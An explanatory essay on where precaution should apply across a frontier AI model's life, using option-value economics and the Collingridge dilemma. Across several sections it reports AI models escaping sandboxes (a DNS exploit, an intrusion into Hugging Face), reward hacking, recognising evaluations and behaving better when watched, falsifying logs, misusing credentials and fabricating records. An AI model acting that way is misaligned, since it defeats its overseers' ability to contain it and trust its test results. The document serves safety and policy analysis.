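# Where precaution should apply in the life of a frontier AI model

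## The stages of a frontier model's life and what precaution asks at each

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable of its time, such as those in OpenAI's GPT series and Anthropic's Claude series. The company that builds one decides how much computing power to spend, how to run the training, which employees may use the result, whether to sell access to the public and what tools to connect. Some companies also publish the model itself for anyone to copy. Each of these choices is a decision point, when the company's own reviewers, an outside tester or a regulator can demand evidence before the next step goes ahead.

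The precautionary principle, which became prominent through environmental law, is roughly the rule that people should guard against a serious danger before they have proof of it. The rule leaves open at which decision point in a frontier model's life to apply it. The choice matters because both the evidence and the ability to turn back change from one stage to the next.

### From plan to release

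A frontier model's life begins with planning. Under Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the April 2026 document that sets out how the company handles catastrophic risks, staff record the abilities they expect of each frontier model, the computation it will need and the form of release they intend. They also pick comparable existing models and track the new one against them. There is no model to test yet, so all the safety evidence is forecast. But the developer knows the size of the planned training run, so it is natural to apply a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a rule applies. Meta uses 10^26 arithmetic operations as one of its two tests for whether a model counts as frontier, and it includes later training in the total.

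Pre-training comes next. In this first, long phase the model learns general abilities from large amounts of data, mostly by predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). Developers can follow progress with a measure called log-perplexity. They take the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, and average the negative logarithms:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) Σ log p(tokenᵢ | the tokens before it)

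In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's results on a pretraining metric, measured on a fixed sample of its own code, for which lower values are better. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* gives about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for the point at which models began consistently to solve long-open mathematics problems. Models below 0.80 showed sharp jumps in cybersecurity and mathematics. The metric therefore tracks something important, but it is at best an indirect guide to which dangerous abilities a given training run will produce.

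Training produces weights, the numbers that the model has learned. Anyone with a copy can run the model and alter it, so a thief would want the weights. They change throughout training, and developers save copies, called snapshots, that let people test the unfinished model. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements that can give four outside organisations access to snapshots, source code and training data where an evaluation needs them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR, one of the four, will examine the company's largest reinforcement learning run.

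Reinforcement learning (RL) is a later stage of training in which the model attempts tasks and receives a reward for success, often while using tools such as a command line. A model that acts through tools over many steps with little supervision is called an agent. The reward depends only on what the grader measures, and models sometimes learn to get it in ways the designers did not intend, which researchers call reward hacking.

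An agent can also act in the world during training. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, describes an incident on 20 September 2026 in which a research model in training at OpenAI got past its network isolation by exploiting a misconfiguration in DNS, the internet's system for looking up addresses, and gained limited internet access. OpenAI halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days.

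Testing happens throughout a model's life, although lists of stages usually put it after training. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares developers' published commitments, reports that tests are usually done during training, before deployment and after it. The results need careful reading because a model that can tell when it is being tested may behave differently when it concludes that it isn't. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, showed more signs of recognising tests.

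The most demanding form of evidence is a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a specific activity is acceptably safe. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* quotes OpenAI calling safety cases "an aspirational north star" and conceding that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

Internal deployment begins when the developer's own staff use the model for practical work, whether or not it is ever released to the public. At OpenAI, employees can let a model reach the wider internet and the company's Slack messages, code and infrastructure, as IT之家 notes. Staff at an AI company can also use the model to research the next one, which few customers do. This is the route to recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build more capable successors, which do the same in turn. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra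 as High for self-improvement, and it is the first model at that level that the company has released to the public. Keeping a model in-house is therefore a weaker precaution than it sounds. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that Anthropic made the same point to Axios.

Developers often release a model to a small, chosen group of outsiders before widening access. In a hosted release, the developer runs the model as a service on its own computers, so the weights never leave them. This allows rollback, in which the developer withdraws a model or version and restores an earlier one. Residual harm is the harm that remains after rollback, such as the theft of data that an attacker has already taken with the model's help.

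The same model can also be available in several versions at once. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's safety report for the two models. According to the report, the company planned to offer the version with fewer cybersecurity refusals only to a small, separately approved group, while ordinary subscribers got the restricted one.

Giving a model tools is a separate decision, which the developer or a customer can make at almost any stage. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, which announced in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's Critical level for cybersecurity, reports that "with the right tools and access" the model can discover unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Without the tools, the same weights are much less dangerous. Meta accordingly treats adding new tools to a released model as a possible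 reason to publish a new risk report, if the tools materially raise the model's abilities in dangerous areas.

Open-weight release is the last stage, and many frontier models never reach it. The developer publishes the weights for anyone to download and cannot recall the copies afterwards. Users can also train the model further. Meta therefore tests models that it may release openly against adversaries who can change a model's behaviour through further training. It does not assume this attack for a closed service unless customers can fine-tune the model.

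### How developers divide the sequence

Developers have begun to publish their own accounts of a model's life. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, divides it into three stages. In the research stage, staff train, test and use models in sandboxes (isolated computing environments). In internal deployment, employees use models for practical work. External deployment begins when people and organisations more broadly get access. A model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage.

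During training, OpenAI is least sure of the model's alignment, meaning whether the model reliably acts as its developers intend, so it relies mainly on containment and monitoring. Later the model needs wider access to be useful, and OpenAI has to rely more on alignment. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and the company concluded that sandboxes alone would not contain highly capable models. It now trains frontier models with no live internet access.

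This is the company's account of its own controls, and the reviewers work for it or sit on its foundation's board. The wording is also loose on an important point, since OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group "may" review the decisions. The outside assessors could provide an independent check, but they have only just started work.

Meta divides the later stages more finely. It calls everything from training to pre-release evaluation "development", then lists five forms of deployment.

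| Step in the model's life | OpenAI's stage | Meta's term |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plan and computing budget | before the first stage | planning, ahead of development |
| Pre-training, RL, testing | research | development |
| Use by the company's staff | internal deployment | internal deployment |
| Release to vetted outside parties | external deployment | limited deployment |
| Trial on a small share of product users | external deployment | controlled deployment |
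| General hosted release | external deployment | closed release |
| Publication of the weights | external deployment | open release |

The finer division helps most in the last rows of the table. A three-stage scheme counts both a trial with a small share of users and an open release as external deployment, although a developer can end the trial in an afternoon and can never withdraw the release.

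Capability also affects when safeguards begin. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its rules for dangerous capabilities, a model at the High level needs safeguards before deployment. A model at the Critical level also needs them during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it. In August 2026, OpenAI applied this to Astra before it had a firm finding, saying it could not rule out the Critical level. It paused any work with the model that did not meet its stricter security rules (Help Net Security, *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*, 2026).

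### The precautionary principle

The best-known statement of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). It forbids states to use "lack of full scientific certainty" as "a reason for postponing cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation" where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage". According to the commentary in GDRC's *The Rio Declaration*, Principle 15 was the first to codify the precautionary approach at the global level.

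This is the weak form of the principle, in which scientific uncertainty is no excuse for inaction. Measures must be cost-effective, and states apply the approach "according to their capabilities", but the principle doesn't specify which measures to take. A government could satisfy it with a reporting rule or with a ban.

The strong form shifts the burden of proof to the developer, who must show that a product is safe before it may go ahead. Drug approval is the standard example. The US Food and Drug Administration requires a company to test a new drug in the laboratory and then on people under supervision before approving it for sale, and surveillance continues afterwards because no trial reveals every effect. *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, describes this model and is sceptical of applying it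 to AI. It argues that precaution in general can distort regulators' priorities, justify protectionism and stifle innovation. For large language models, it recommends rules for specific applications over general rules for the technology.

Part of that objection is hard to answer. A drug company tests a drug for a particular disease, but nobody can list all the uses of a general-purpose model, so there is no clear point at which a developer has shown that it is safe. But rules about applications miss harm that starts before a model has any. The September incident happened in a training run, when the model had no customers or applications, so a rule for medical or banking software would not have covered it. The strong form is more workable for training runs because the developer has to prove a narrower claim (that this run, in this environment, cannot reach the internet).

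In practice, the two forms of precaution overlap. OpenAI followed the strong form's logic when it tightened controls because it could not rule out a Critical rating, since this put the burden on showing that the danger was absent. But its response was moderate, because work that met the new rules continued.

### What precaution can demand

Whichever form of precaution a company or government adopts, it can choose among notice, testing, conditions, delay and refusal, listed from lightest to heaviest.

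Notice means telling someone. Meta commits to assessing the catastrophic risks of using its models internally and to giving the relevant authorities a summary "as appropriate", which lets the company decide when. Giving notice takes little effort and does not stop anything by itself, but an authority that hears early can ask for more.

Testing takes staff time and computing power, and the developer must give testers access to models it would rather keep secret. Before deploying Astra, OpenAI planned to have government agencies and independent safety organisations evaluate the model's cybersecurity abilities.

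Conditions let the step go ahead with limits attached, as with the release of GPT-6.2 Astra. In an internal OpenAI test on recently disclosed flaws in Chrome and its V8 engine, the model ran code of the attacker's choosing in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI released it with tighter limits on risky cybersecurity requests. According to Infobae, the company admitted that the limits hamper some legitimate research into vulnerabilities, and that the new models are less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted security work. Monitoring also costs money, because the system OpenAI built in the summer adds an estimated 20% to the computing power spent on running the models it monitors, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

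Delay has become fairly common. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused RL for two weeks on its latest models meant for deployment, and Anthropic says it postponed a step of pre-training to strengthen security. These pauses were short and the companies chose them, so they provide little evidence of the downsides of a long delay imposed from outside.

Refusal is the rarest precaution. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was not good enough at staying within its authorisation, then released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months later. OpenAI refused to release one version, which for customers meant a delay. Meta's written policy has moved away from refusal. Its 2025 framework prescribed "Stop" for a model at the critical threshold, while the 2026 version prescribes "Develop with Mitigations".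 The change is smaller than the labels suggest, because a model whose risks Meta cannot reduce still may not proceed, but the default is now to reduce the risks and continue rather than to stop. Exame reports that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic are debating whether to keep future models inside the laboratories or to stop training more advanced ones. Neither company has announced such a decision.

Any of these measures could apply at almost any decision point, and each imposes some burden. Before training starts, the developer knows least about the model but can still abandon it without leaving anything behind. After an open release, evidence accumulates daily, but the developer can no longer recall the copies. The choices between these two points depend on option value (the worth of keeping a choice open until more is known), and legislators have to pick which points their duties will cover.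 Given the burdens, at which decision point does precaution do the most good?

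## Why irreversibility is a reason to wait, and when it is not

The last moment before an irreversible step is an obvious candidate for precaution. The Rio Declaration singles out "serious or irreversible damage", and the economic case for treating irreversible steps differently goes back to two 1974 articles about land.

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered a society deciding whether to develop a wilderness area it could never restore, before anyone knows how much the preserved land will be worth. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring highway around Paris that threatened public forests. If the planners build now, they get the highway sooner, but anything they later learn about the forest's value will come too late to affect the decision. If they wait, they can still build next year, and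 they will know more when they choose.

Analysts who use conventional appraisals miss this because they replace each uncertain quantity with its average and compare the totals. Henry proved that a planner who works this way chooses the irreversible option too often, even if the planner does not particularly dislike risk.

Arrow and Fisher's term for the missing item is quasi-option value. The OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying a commitment to an irreversible action, and notes that it requires uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn, all at once. It makes the idea of option value exact:

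quasi-option value = (value of waiting, if news will come) − (value of waiting, if no news will come)

### A worked example

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to publish a model's weights. Use of the model is worth 10 in each of two periods, in arbitrary units. The model has a 0.1 probability of being dangerous, in which case publishing it causes harm of 150, all in the second period. After the first period, everyone finds out whether it is dangerous. The sums below are expected values without discounting.

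| Choice | First period | Second period if safe (0.9) | Second period if dangerous (0.1) | Expected total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Publish the weights now | 10 | 10 | 10 − 150 | 5 |
| Wait, then publish only if safe | 0 | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Wait, learn nothing, never publish | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Host the model, withdraw on bad news | 10 | 10 | 0 | 19 |
| The same, but a fifth of the harm survives withdrawal | 10 | 10 | −30 | 16 |

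Publishing now is worth 20 − 15 = 5, so it passes an appraisal that ignores learning. Waiting is worth more, 0.9 × 10 = 9, even though it gives up half the model's useful life, because the developer then publishes only if the model turns out to be safe.

If no news were coming, a developer that had waited would face the same gamble in the second period for half the benefit. Publishing then would be worth 10 − 15 = −5, so it would not publish, and waiting would be worth 0. The quasi-option value is therefore 9 − 0 = 9. The news is worth less than this overall, because without it the developer would publish at once and get 5. The news raises its best result from 5 to 9, so it should pay at most 4 for a test that supplies the news. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) showed that quasi-option value and the value of information are distinct and that one sets a bound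 on the other.

*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) gives the matching rule for companies, which is to make an irreversible investment only when deferring it costs more than the expected value of the information gained by waiting. In the example, waiting without learning anything would leave the developer 5 worse off, and the information is worth 9, so the developer should wait.

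The result depends on the probability of harm, p. Publishing now is worth 20 − 150p and waiting is worth 10(1 − p), so the two are equal at p = 1/14, or about 7%. Below that, publishing now is better than waiting. Above 2/15, or about 13%, publishing now has a negative expected value, so it also fails the conventional appraisal. Irreversibility therefore changes the decision only when the probability is between about 7% and 13%.

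That band is fairly narrow, and its width depends mostly on how much of the model's useful life the delay uses up. If the news came after a tenth of that life instead of half, waiting would lose 2 out of 20, and the lower limit would fall to about 1.5%. Short delays that produce real information are the easiest to justify. The choice only requires judging whether a new model's chance of being dangerous is above or below one in 14, which may be possible even though nobody can put that chance at exactly 9%.

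These sums count the harm to everyone. A developer that expected to bear only half of it would value publishing at 20 − 7.5 = 12.5 and waiting at 9, so it would publish. Outside reviewers and a company might therefore disagree about a delay even when they accept the same evidence.

Hosting does much better than either waiting or publishing, because the developer gets both the first period's use and the news. This advantage shrinks as more of the harm remains after withdrawal. If withdrawal undoes all the harm, hosting is worth 10 + 9 = 19. If a fifth of the harm remains, it is worth 16. If more than two-thirds remains, hosting is worth less than waiting, and the ability to switch the service off no longer justifies an early release. The table favours hosting over publishing because it gives both the same worth per period, although published weights allow uses that a hosted service does not.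 Publishing would have to be worth 17 per period to match hosting's best case of 19.

### How much delay has to teach

The whole case for waiting depended on the information that arrived after the first period. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher's result assumes "independent learning", meaning that the information arrives with time whether or not anyone develops the land. This is reasonable for a forest, since people can study it without cutting it down.

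Some useful evidence about a model arrives even if it is not released, as testers find new weaknesses or researchers learn from similar models. Other evidence comes only from large numbers of people using the model for purposes the company did not foresee. If all the useful evidence were of the second kind, not releasing the model would be worth 0 in the example, less than publishing now. But hosting it would still be worth 19 (or 16), so the need to learn from use is a stronger reason for a small, reversible release than for publication.

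The information gained by waiting may also be unreliable. Suppose the developer spends the first period on a test that never raises a false alarm but misses a share m of dangerous models. Each missed model produces a net loss of 150 − 10 = 140, so waiting is worth 9 − 14m. If the test misses half of the dangerous models, waiting is worth 2, which is worse than publishing straight away. The test has to catch more than five in seven, or about 71%, for waiting to be the better choice. A test that models can recognise might not catch that many.

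What a developer does during a delay matters. A six-month pause without any testing has all the drawbacks of a delay and almost none of the benefit, unless outsiders learn something in the meantime.

### When better information does not favour caution

Expecting to know more later is not always a reason to commit less now. In *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, Epstein (1980) studied a person who makes a decision, receives a signal about the future, and then decides again. He asked how the first decision changes if the person expects a more informative signal.

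For an all-or-nothing irreversible choice, the prospect of a better signal can only favour caution. A more informative signal can raise the value of leaving the choice open and can never lower it, but it doesn't change the value of committing, because a person who has committed cannot act on it. Anyone who would wait for a poor signal would therefore also wait for a better one. Epstein gets a similar result for a planner who can pave farmland a piece at a time but can never turn a highway back into a farm. The more the planner expects to learn, the more farmland they leave unpaved in the first period.

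The rule does not always hold in Epstein's example of a saver, who divides a sum of money over three periods and learns something about the return on savings before the second decision. Money spent in the first period is gone, but the prospect of better information does not always lead the saver to spend less then. The effect depends on the saver's relative risk aversion, which measures how quickly extra money loses its value to that person. The prospect of better information increases saving if this number is below 1, reduces it if the number is above 1, and makes no difference at exactly 1. Better information gives the saver more to gain from having money later, but it also makes the future look better, so there is less need to save for it. Epstein finds the same ambiguity for a firm that must order machines before it knows the price of its product and can hire workers afterwards. If workers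 can easily replace machines, the prospect of better information leads the firm to order fewer machines. Otherwise it orders more.

According to a later paper, *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, the tendency towards caution holds more widely than economists had generally recognised, but it fails when people are very unwilling to trade benefits in one period for benefits in another.

Publishing the weights of a particular model is close to Epstein's all-or-nothing case. A developer can publish a smaller model first, but it cannot publish a tenth of the weights to test the effects. Most other decisions in a model's life are matters of degree, such as how much computing power to commit to a training run or how many customers to admit in the first month. The theory gives no general answer for these decisions, and Hanemann likewise found in a 1989 article that some of the conclusions about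 option value change once development can be partial. Applying the argument to the size of a training run therefore requires a calculation for that case.

### Precaution has irreversible costs too

Some of the costs of precaution can also be irreversible. *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck, 1998) describes two irreversibilities with opposite implications for when to act. Pollution may do permanent damage, which favours acting early. But the policy also has sunk (unrecoverable) costs, such as the price of the scrubbers that a coal-burning power company has to install, and these favour waiting until the need is clearer. Pindyck reports a result by the economist Charles Kolstad that if a policy has no sunk costs and the pollution is permanent, faster learning means society should pollute less at the start. Once some of the policy's costs are sunk, uncertainty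 can raise or lower the best starting level of pollution.

In Pindyck's own models, a pollutant builds up over time and a government can cut emissions permanently, at a cost it cannot recover. In each model, more uncertainty means that the government should act later. In one example, the pollution never decays and the policy costs $4 billion. If the government can predict the growth of the pollution exactly, it should act at once, whatever the current level. With some randomness in the growth, it should wait until the stock passes 6.74 million tons, and with four times as much randomness, until it passes 16.21 million. Greater uncertainty is a reason to delay the precaution here even though the damage is completely irreversible.

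This happens because the cut commits society to the whole future path of lower emissions, while a short delay adds only that period's pollution. Pindyck concedes that assuming every cost of the policy is sunk may be extreme. Saphores and Carr also weigh permanent damage against sunk abatement costs, but they reach almost the opposite conclusion. They find no simple effect when uncertainty is small, but when it is large enough, the government should curb emissions immediately.

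Pindyck's reasoning fits some decisions about AI much better than others. It requires a harm that accumulates slowly, so that a little more waiting does a little more damage. It fits poorly with publishing a model's weights, which is irreversible from the first day, while holding them back for a month commits nobody to anything. It does apply to heavy and lasting precautions, such as passing a statute that is hard to repeal or cancelling a project whose staff then leave. Pindyck mentions that Kolstad also found temporary emission cuts better than permanent ones, and a pause with an end date has a similar advantage over a ban.

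Delay can also lose benefits for good. In the worked example, the developer that waits permanently loses the benefits of the first period's use. If that use were worth more than 14 instead of 10, publishing now would be better than waiting, even with a one-in-ten chance of harm. This might be true of a model that could speed up work on a vaccine during an epidemic, when the deaths during the delay would be irreversible.

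### Severity and the cost of reversal

*Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) extends this objection to every loss, because time runs one way and every loss is therefore irreversible in some sense. If an oil project in Alaska starts five years late, nobody gets the oil when they otherwise would have. An afternoon spent on tennis instead of work can't be recovered either. Calling a loss irreversible therefore doesn't settle which way a decision should go.

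Sunstein offers two narrower meanings of irreversibility. One is option value, which supports spending extra to stay flexible and, he thinks, fits climate change best. The other concerns losses that are different in kind from whatever people gain in exchange, such as the extinction of a species. He argues that this second meaning calls for a certain way of thinking about the problem but doesn't determine which policy to choose. The worked example handles such losses poorly, because its arithmetic treats a harm of 150 the same whether it stands for stolen money or deaths.

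His climate example also shows that keeping options open can mean acting quickly. Greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for centuries, so it may be best to cut emissions before learning more. A developer with unpublished weights keeps its options open by holding them back. In both cases the argument favours the course that is easier to undo.

The earlier article *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006) treats permanence and severity separately. It proposes buying an option to prevent irreversible harms of unknown size and likelihood later, and taking special precautions against the worst case when a catastrophe is possible. The distinction is useful because a permanent harm can be trivial. If the worst anyone could do with a published model were to write more spam, it would hardly matter that nobody could recall the weights. Reversal can also be partial, as with the hosted release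 that still leaves a fifth of its harm. *Real Option AI* (Buhai, 2025) models AI releases along these lines, with cheap, reversible patches and costly, less reversible changes of direction, but its stakes are a firm's reputation and profits, not harm to others.

### A test for each decision point

These arguments come down to three questions to ask before a step goes ahead:

- What would be lost for good, even after the developer had paid to reverse the step?
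- How large is that loss, compared with what delay would itself lose for good?
- Would delay teach anything that could change the decision?

The worked example weighs a one-in-ten chance of a harm of 150 against a certain loss of 10, and assumes that news will settle the matter. Changing any one of these assumptions can reverse the choice between waiting and publishing.

If a developer would learn nothing by delaying, waiting is the wrong precaution, and the developer still has to choose between accepting the risk, reducing it with conditions, and refusing. At a one-in-five chance of harm, publishing the weights in the example is worth 20 − 30 = −10, so a developer that expects no news should refuse outright. All three answers can also change as a model moves from plan to release, because a developer usually learns more about its model while losing the ability to turn back.

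## The Collingridge dilemma at each stage

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that early in a technology's life, people can easily change its course but know too little about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are apparent, control has become "costly and slow".

*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 it was easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the lead in petrol. Today the effects are plain, but change is difficult because the car has become entrenched. Other technologies have grown up around it, and many of them would have to change too.

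### Collingridge's remedy

Collingridge thought that attempts to predict the effects of a new technology were bound to fail, so he worked on the other half of the dilemma, the difficulty of changing a technology once it is established. He advised making decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and the mistake does little damage before they fix it. He considered this equivalent to choosing systems that are easy to control and to keeping future options open. His approach is close to option value but doesn't use probabilities, because he thought that people deciding about a new technology know too little to assign any.

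Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, recover parts of Collingridge's advice that later writers neglected. When nobody knows how much it will cost to correct a mistake, he preferred options with low fixed costs, because less money is lost if they turn out badly. He also listed signs of an inflexible technology, including long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He applied them to nuclear power and the US space shuttle, among other cases. A frontier training run shows these four signs to some degree.

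Croy's main objection is that flexibility costs money, and someone has to decide how much of it to buy. In 1908 nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution from cars, since nobody knew it would need monitoring. If prediction is impossible, he argues, so is choosing the most correctable path. This is a good criticism of Collingridge's claim to manage without prediction, but it weakens his remedy less for frontier models, because developers already know roughly what some forms of correction cost, such as the 20% extra computing power OpenAI estimated for its monitoring. They know much less about the harm the spending would prevent, so they still need at least a rough forecast of it.

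### Knowledge and control by stage

| Stage | Main source of knowledge | What the developer can still do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | forecasts and comparison with earlier models | cancel the run and leave nothing behind |
| During training | tests on snapshots | stop, change the training or delete the model |
| Internal use | the staff's daily work with the model | cut off access, but not undo what the model has done |
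| Hosted release | large numbers of customers, some of them hostile | restrict the model or roll it back, with some residual harm |
| After publication of the weights | experiments by anyone with a copy | warn people and help them defend themselves |

Before training, developers forecast with scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to earlier runs. They relate the amount of training computation to the model's average error in predicting the next token. A common form is:

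average error ≈ E + k × C^(−α)

Here C is the computation, E is the error that no amount of computation removes, and k and α are constants that researchers estimate from smaller runs. The formula can be accurate and still be little help in predicting a specific ability. Suppose breaking into a computer takes 100 steps and any mistake ruins the attempt. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time succeeds in 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, of attempts. At 99%, it succeeds in about 37%. Real agents can often recover from mistakes, so these numbers are only an illustration. But they show how a small, predictable improvement can turn an ability from negligible to dangerous, and they are consistent with the sharp jumps that OpenAI saw in models below 0.80 on its pretraining metric.

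Control at this point is also less complete than the table suggests. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres. A company that has paid for a data centre will want to use it. Collingridge also thought that competition narrows the options people are willing to consider. A developer can still cancel a particular run and use the computers for something else, so the pressure makes refusal harder but not impossible.

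Testing snapshots of a model during training replaces some forecasting with observation, but later training may change the model. Internal use and hosted release then bring in people who use it for purposes the testers did not think of. Control falls a little at each step, mainly because the model may already have done some harm and customers come to depend on it.

After the weights are published, many more people can study the model's internal workings as well as its answers, so this is when the most is known about what it can do. But the developer no longer has records of how people use the model, as it did when the model ran on its own computers. It may therefore learn more about the model's abilities but less about the harm the model does.

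### When tests do not deliver the knowledge

People discover some of a model's abilities only after release, because nobody had yet found how to elicit them. OpenAI began offering GPT-3 models to outsiders in 2020. In 2022 researchers showed that models of this family did much better on arithmetic problems, with no change to their weights, when the prompt led them to write out intermediate steps. A test before release measures only what the testers know how to elicit, so it sets a lower limit on the model's abilities. According to Bengio and colleagues, improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after initial training, which makes early tests go out of date sooner.

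Tests also fail when models recognise them. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), by Schoen and Nitishinskaya, restates a finding about the company's reasoning model o3 that OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, first reported in 2025. The researchers tested whether o3 behaves as intended and counted how often its written reasoning mentioned that it was being tested. The rate rose from 2% to 20.6% over part of o3's RL. This was before any safety training, and the RL did not include tests of this kind, so the habit emerged from training for general ability.

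Newer models seem to be better at telling tests from real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, gave 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. The score is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing gives 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each of the three closed families (Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google's) did best. This measures what models can do when asked, which is probably more than they do unprompted. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reports a research lab's finding that Chinese models went from almost no test awareness to near American levels within months.

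Recognising a test does not always make a model look safer than it is, but it did in one experiment. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempts a model to cheat. The model took the shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, since it took a couple of days and used the setting most likely to show a difference.

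Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found the opposite at OpenAI. They compared how six models behaved in a test of whether agents respect warnings and in similar situations from real programming work. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) gives the figures. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, and 22.8% of the time when they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material. In a follow-up experiment, telling the models only that this was a test made no significant difference, but telling them its purpose improved their results if the stated purpose was right and worsened them if it was wrong.

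Hsu and Arnesen's result suggests that a model's guess about what the testers want matters more than whether it notices the test, though they matched tests to real cases only approximately and studied only six models from one company. In *SayDo* (2026), a set of safety tests for models that control robots, one model wrote that the environment was a simulated test and that the "correct" behaviour might be to refuse to pour a liquid. It then guessed that the testers wanted the liquid poured, and poured it.

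A model may mention tests less often without thinking about them less. In one o3 scenario that tests whether the model will falsify a log, reasoning about graders and oversight fell from 54.9% of runs late in RL to 2.7% in the released model, while misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya cannot yet tell whether the model learned to behave well or learned to leave that reasoning unwritten. The same doubt applies to a report in the trade publication Forkast that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned alignment tests in 16% of Apollo's samples, compared with 43% for a snapshot of GPT-5.5.

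Errors in both directions reduce the value of waiting for a test. In the worked example on publishing weights, waiting for a test that misses a share m of dangerous models was worth 9 − 14m. If the test also wrongly flags a share f of safe ones, waiting is worth:

9(1 − f) − 14m

If a test is wrong a fifth of the time in each direction, waiting is worth 7.2 − 2.8 = 4.4, less than the 5 from publishing immediately. This is a reason to get some of the evidence from hosted use, which the developer can still cut off. OpenAI now combines fixed tests with observation during training and use, and with auditing agents that search for failures. According to Infobae, the audits caught models using other people's credentials and fabricating records.

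### Is the dilemma too simple?

Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, question three assumptions behind the dilemma, about time, power and knowledge. Collingridge is vague about what counts as early or late. He pictures outsiders steering a technology as it moves from science to the market, although researchers also shape it. By knowledge he means knowledge of future consequences, but people can also assess present intentions.

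The point about time applies well to AI. A company may be selling one model while it trains the next, so its work is at an early and a late stage at once, and it learns something about the new model from customers of the old one. The point about intentions is useful before training, when a regulator can ask what a model is for and whether the developer means to publish the weights, without forecasting the model's abilities. But a review of intentions would have missed the training run that reached the internet in September, because nobody intended that to happen. Liebert and Schmidt still consider the dilemma relevant and doubt that anyone can eliminate it completely.

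Parson, a professor of environmental law, makes a stronger objection in *Social Control of Technological Risks*. He argues that knowledge and control vary independently from case to case, so strong control can make up for weak knowledge. His main example is civilian nuclear power. Engineers could not reliably calculate the risk of rare accidents, but competent organisations ran a fairly small number of plants with several layers of protection, and Parson judges the safety record a success. In contrast, he worries about gene-editing kits that hobbyists can buy for about $200. He also lists AI among the weakly defined technologies that are hard to regulate because so much depends on how people use them.

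Frontier models can move from one of Parson's groups to the other. Until their weights are published, a few companies hold them in a few data centres, which makes layered controls possible even when the tests are poor. After that, they are more like the gene-editing kits. The dilemma is therefore mildest when a developer chooses to keep strong control of a model and never gives it up.

Parson recommends adopting some controls before knowledge is firm and designing them so that regulators can tighten or loosen them later. This addresses Bengio and colleagues' worry that acting too early can entrench ineffective rules. It also applies Collingridge's remedy to the rules themselves.

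### What staged release can buy

Staged release avoids the dilemma for harms that are common, quick and visible, because a developer that widens access only after good results gains knowledge before it gives up much control. If a model often deleted files without permission, a few thousand users would expose the problem within days, and the developer could withdraw the model.

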